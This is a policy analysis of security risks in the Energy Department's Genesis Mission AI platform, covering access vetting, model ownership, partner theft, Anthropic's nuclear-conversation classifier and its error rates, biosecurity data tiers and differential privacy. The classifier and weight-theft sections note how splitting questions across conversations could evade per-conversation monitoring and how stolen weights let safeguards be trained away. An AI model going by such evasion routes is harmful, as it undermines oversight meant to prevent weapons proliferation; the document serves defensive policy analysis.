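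The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) counts 342 institutions in the selected projects: 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 nonprofits and 14 others. That figure overstates how many can use the system so far. The announcement says that the winners "will gain access". In May, Childers (2026), in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*, described a system open only to approved people at Energy Department laboratories. By the autumn, the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limited access to teams on the smaller, first-phase projects that had separate approval for its gateway to AI models.

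The gateway offers approved teams a chat service and a connection for their own software. According to the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, tools for finding data and running AI agents are planned but not yet active. So current users mostly have convenient access to general-purpose models, which carries little risk of leaking an archive. The risk will grow as the department adds laboratory datasets and models trained on them. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a July video advertising fast, broad access, in which users would pick a model, generate a key and start working.

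According to the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* guide, everyone must apply for an account, and the operators review each application. The lead researcher on a project then approves each member. Staff at several laboratories log in with their existing credentials, while people from institutions outside that system get a new account with a password of at least 16 characters. The guide doesn't specify what the operators check. The executive order behind the Genesis Mission requires rigorous vetting, and a lead researcher who wants a capable colleague on the team may not be the right person to do it.

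### Company partners and the ownership of models

Companies supply much of the platform. The formal arrangements began with the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). By July 2026 the Genesis consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 outside organisations. The Department of Energy (2026) put the members' commitments at more than $800 million. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October. Nvidia promised $1 billion of this, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million.

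Some partners' models already work with laboratory material. Anthropic has written that Claude can access fifty years of Energy Department research and look for patterns in old data that people missed. This is a good scientific use of an archive, but the same search could turn up a mosaic, a set of individually harmless records that together reveal sensitive information.

Nobody has settled who owns a model trained on several laboratories' data. Lee's panel described three parties with a claim: the laboratory that supplied the data, the operator of the computers, and the government office that paid for the work. Existing agreements do not make clear who controls the model, who may use it, or what happens to it if the partnership ends.

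Ownership affects security because somebody must have the power to withdraw a model. If a laboratory finds that one of its reports should never have gone into a shared corpus, it can delete its own copy, but it may have no right to make the other parties retrain the model or stop using it. A company that believes it owns the weights might also want to take them elsewhere.

The executive order addresses part of this by requiring the Energy Department to produce, among other things, standard model-sharing agreements and clear policies on ownership and licensing, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. In December 2025, BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* noted that the order came with no public rules on ownership or on when to classify a model derived from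 government data. The department's model-building consortium has since set up a unit for intellectual property and partnerships, according to the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, but Lee's panel still treated the question as open in 2026.

### Theft from a weaker partner

Classified weapons systems run on isolated networks, but *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank), points out that much of the computing around them does not. AI training systems, storage areas and shared cloud tools often sit in less protected spaces. If a company develops commercial AI there, an intruder who came to steal the company's model weights might also learn something about nuclear work.

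CSIS also expects attackers to target the laboratories' partners rather than the laboratories themselves. Each new institution or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, and they can steal laboratory data from a company that holds it. Chinese state-linked hackers have already used stolen software keys and cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

The more institutions have access, the more likely it is that an attacker will steal an account from at least one of them. If each of 342 institutions had a 1% chance per year of losing an account, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose an account in a given year is 1 − 0.99³⁴², or about 97%. At 0.1% each, it would still be 29%. These rates are invented, but they suggest that the operators should assume somebody will steal an account and limit what any one account can reach. Theft of the weights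 would be worse, because the thief could train away any safeguards and keep using the model indefinitely, while a stolen account is useful only until someone notices.

CSIS also warns that officials might mistake commercial espionage near a weapons laboratory for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully than the theft deserved. The prospect of such a response could deter some attackers, but it also makes a misunderstanding more dangerous.

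CSIS bases its case on attackers' incentives and on break-ins elsewhere. It cites no theft of laboratory data by these routes, and its analysis predates the design of the American Science Cloud. It recommended checking identities before granting access to laboratory datasets and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. The cloud's account approvals partly meet the first recommendation, but the second would be hard to follow with a model that companies and universities train together on everyone's data.

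### The nuclear classifier

A company that keeps its weights private can also check what people do with the model. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Anthropic introduced a classifier it had built from the NNSA's list of warning signs. The classifier judges whether a conversation looks like an attempt to develop nuclear weapons, not whether Claude's answer is correct or secret.

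The classifier was difficult to test because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so they used invented prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA staff checked the results against the correct labels, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

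The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. Those figures reveal the make-up of the test. If h is the share of prompts that were worrying:

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962

This gives h = 0.73, so only about 80 of 300 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

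Even a small false-alarm rate matters here, as it does with a filter for rare documents. If 50 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were worrying, the classifier would catch about 47 of them. With a false-alarm rate of just 1%, it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a portion of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic published no detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic.

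Reviewing several conversations together may also be the better way to detect a mosaic. A classifier that flags talk of weapons would probably miss someone who asks about an alloy on Monday, furnaces on Tuesday and an old accident on Wednesday. A system that checked all three conversations might detect the pattern, if the person used one account and the system was set up to look for such combinations.

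Anthropic's classifier is a separate program on its own servers, so it doesn't protect openly released weights, which anyone can download and run without a classifier. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes sandboxes, detailed logs and human approval for the planned open-weight model, but these safeguards are part of the system in which the department and Arcee AI will run the model and are not built into the weights.

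### Grading biological data by risk

Controls can also apply to the data before anyone trains a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on how much each kind of data would add to a model's dangerous abilities.

| Level | Data, in broad terms | Access | Some of the added security |
|---|---|---|---|
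| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General data on a broad group of viruses | Managed access | Audit logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How certain animal viruses behave | Verified identity | Hardware keys and hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people behave | Approval for each use | A secure research environment |
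| BDL-4 | Altered viruses that are worse than natural ones | Screening beforehand | The same environment with stricter identity checks |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data, and only checked results come out. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way for health records. For models trained on the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid exporting the weights. They acknowledge that existing environments have not handled large AI training runs and may need special computing clusters.

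The levels would cover only new data, not records already in an archive. But the Genesis Mission is paying for automated laboratories that will produce many biological measurements, and these could be controlled before anyone has copied them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that controlling such data could even make it safer to publish models, because people who wanted to retrain a model for harm would lack the data to do so.

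The proposal assumes that a model learns abilities closely related to its data. According to the proposal, however, some models predict how well a virus will do from sequences, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels restrict. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein model also regained part of its ability from measurements of non-viral proteins, which the proposal would class as BDL-0. If models routinely generalise like this, the boundaries between levels will need redrawing.

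More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this general kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a related framework from the NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, that grades biological AI models instead of data and sets access to each model according to its risk. The two approaches complement each other reasonably well, since a model trained on harmless data could still be dangerous.

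### Limiting the influence of each record

Bloomfield and colleagues also want secure environments to stop people extracting training data from the models built there. An established technique for this is differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any one record. In ordinary training, a rare but striking document can pull the weights a long way. Differentially private training caps how far each record can pull them, then adds enough random noise to hide what remains. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for every record and every possible outcome:

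P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record)

The same holds with the two sides swapped. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection. When ε is 0.1, adding a record can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. If k records bear on the same secret, the limit becomes e^(kε):

| Records that bear on the secret | Largest possible change when ε is 0.1 |
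|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 times |
| 3 | 1.35 times |
| 50 | 148 times |
| 500 | no practical limit |

The alloy study, the furnace catalogue and the accident summary are three records, so together they could make the model at most 1.35 times as likely to state what the building made. Differential privacy therefore protects a secret spread across a few records. It gives almost no protection to a secret hinted at in hundreds of reports, because it allows a model to learn whatever many records have in common. Each hidden city in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment had 5,045 training documents. The guarantee is also weaker if the archive contains the same report under several titles.

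Differential privacy hides useful facts as well as secret ones. If only one laboratory ever measured how a metal behaves at some temperature, a model trained with strong privacy will barely learn the result, and rare results are a large part of an archive's value. The technique also protects only the model's weights, so it doesn't help when an agent retrieves and reads the three documents.

### The case for openness

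American policy has favoured open research for four decades. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. It does not cover industrial development and production, where secrecy is normal. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Otherwise, it may restrict federally funded fundamental research only where a statute provides for it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks.

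Officials wrote the directive during a period of alarm about Soviet access to American science, so they knew that openness would help rivals, but they judged that it helped the United States more. They also wanted a clear rule, because scientists can obey a ban on sharing classified work but can only guess at what counts as "sensitive". Biosecurity Data Levels would restrict unclassified research, which fits the directive best if Congress passes a law authorizing them. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to act, but would have NIH start alone if Congress is slow.

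It is less clear how the directive applies to a trained model. Each paper in an open corpus may be fundamental research, and a science model trained on those papers looks like a product of that research. But under the directive, classification is the proper control, and an agency can classify a compilation of open papers if it reveals something the individual papers don't.

Shared data has produced some of the best results in AI for science. CSIS quotes David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, giving much of the credit to the quality of biology's databases. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues that American biological data is already too scattered and incompatible, and proposes managed access as a way to share more of it. A well-run approval system would be an improvement for data that is now closed.

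However, approval systems are often poorly run. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and nearly impossible to appeal. They therefore propose guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. The Federation of American Scientists similarly criticizes research-security rules as costly and blames them for shutting out talented researchers with foreign connections. The White House's August 2026 strategy calls for both new security measures and efforts to attract the best scientists from abroad, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

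Delays during an epidemic can lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed data levels would have worked in the first weeks of the outbreak, when researchers everywhere needed data on a new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exemption helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but the most valuable data may come earlier.

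The Energy Department makes a practical argument for open weights. A laboratory may need to run a model on its own computers, adapt it to a narrow field, and keep the same version for years so that others can repeat the work. A company can change or withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers. These are good reasons for laboratories to hold the weights, but giving the weights to approved institutions without publishing them would also meet most of these needs.

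Publishing a model also makes the review of its training material more important. The Department of Energy (2026) lists five stages for judging contributions to its open models: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. No stage explicitly checks for dual-use knowledge, although "rights and handling" could include such a check. In the first round, applications for pretraining data closed on 14 August and the selected material was due on 28 August. Two weeks is hardly enough time to work out what someone could learn from a large collection as a whole, though it is enough to confirm that each document is already public.

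The department could offer Genesis-Science-1 through the American Science Cloud for some months before publishing the weights. During that time, scientists could use the model, the NNSA could study their questions and its answers, and the department could still withdraw it if something went wrong.
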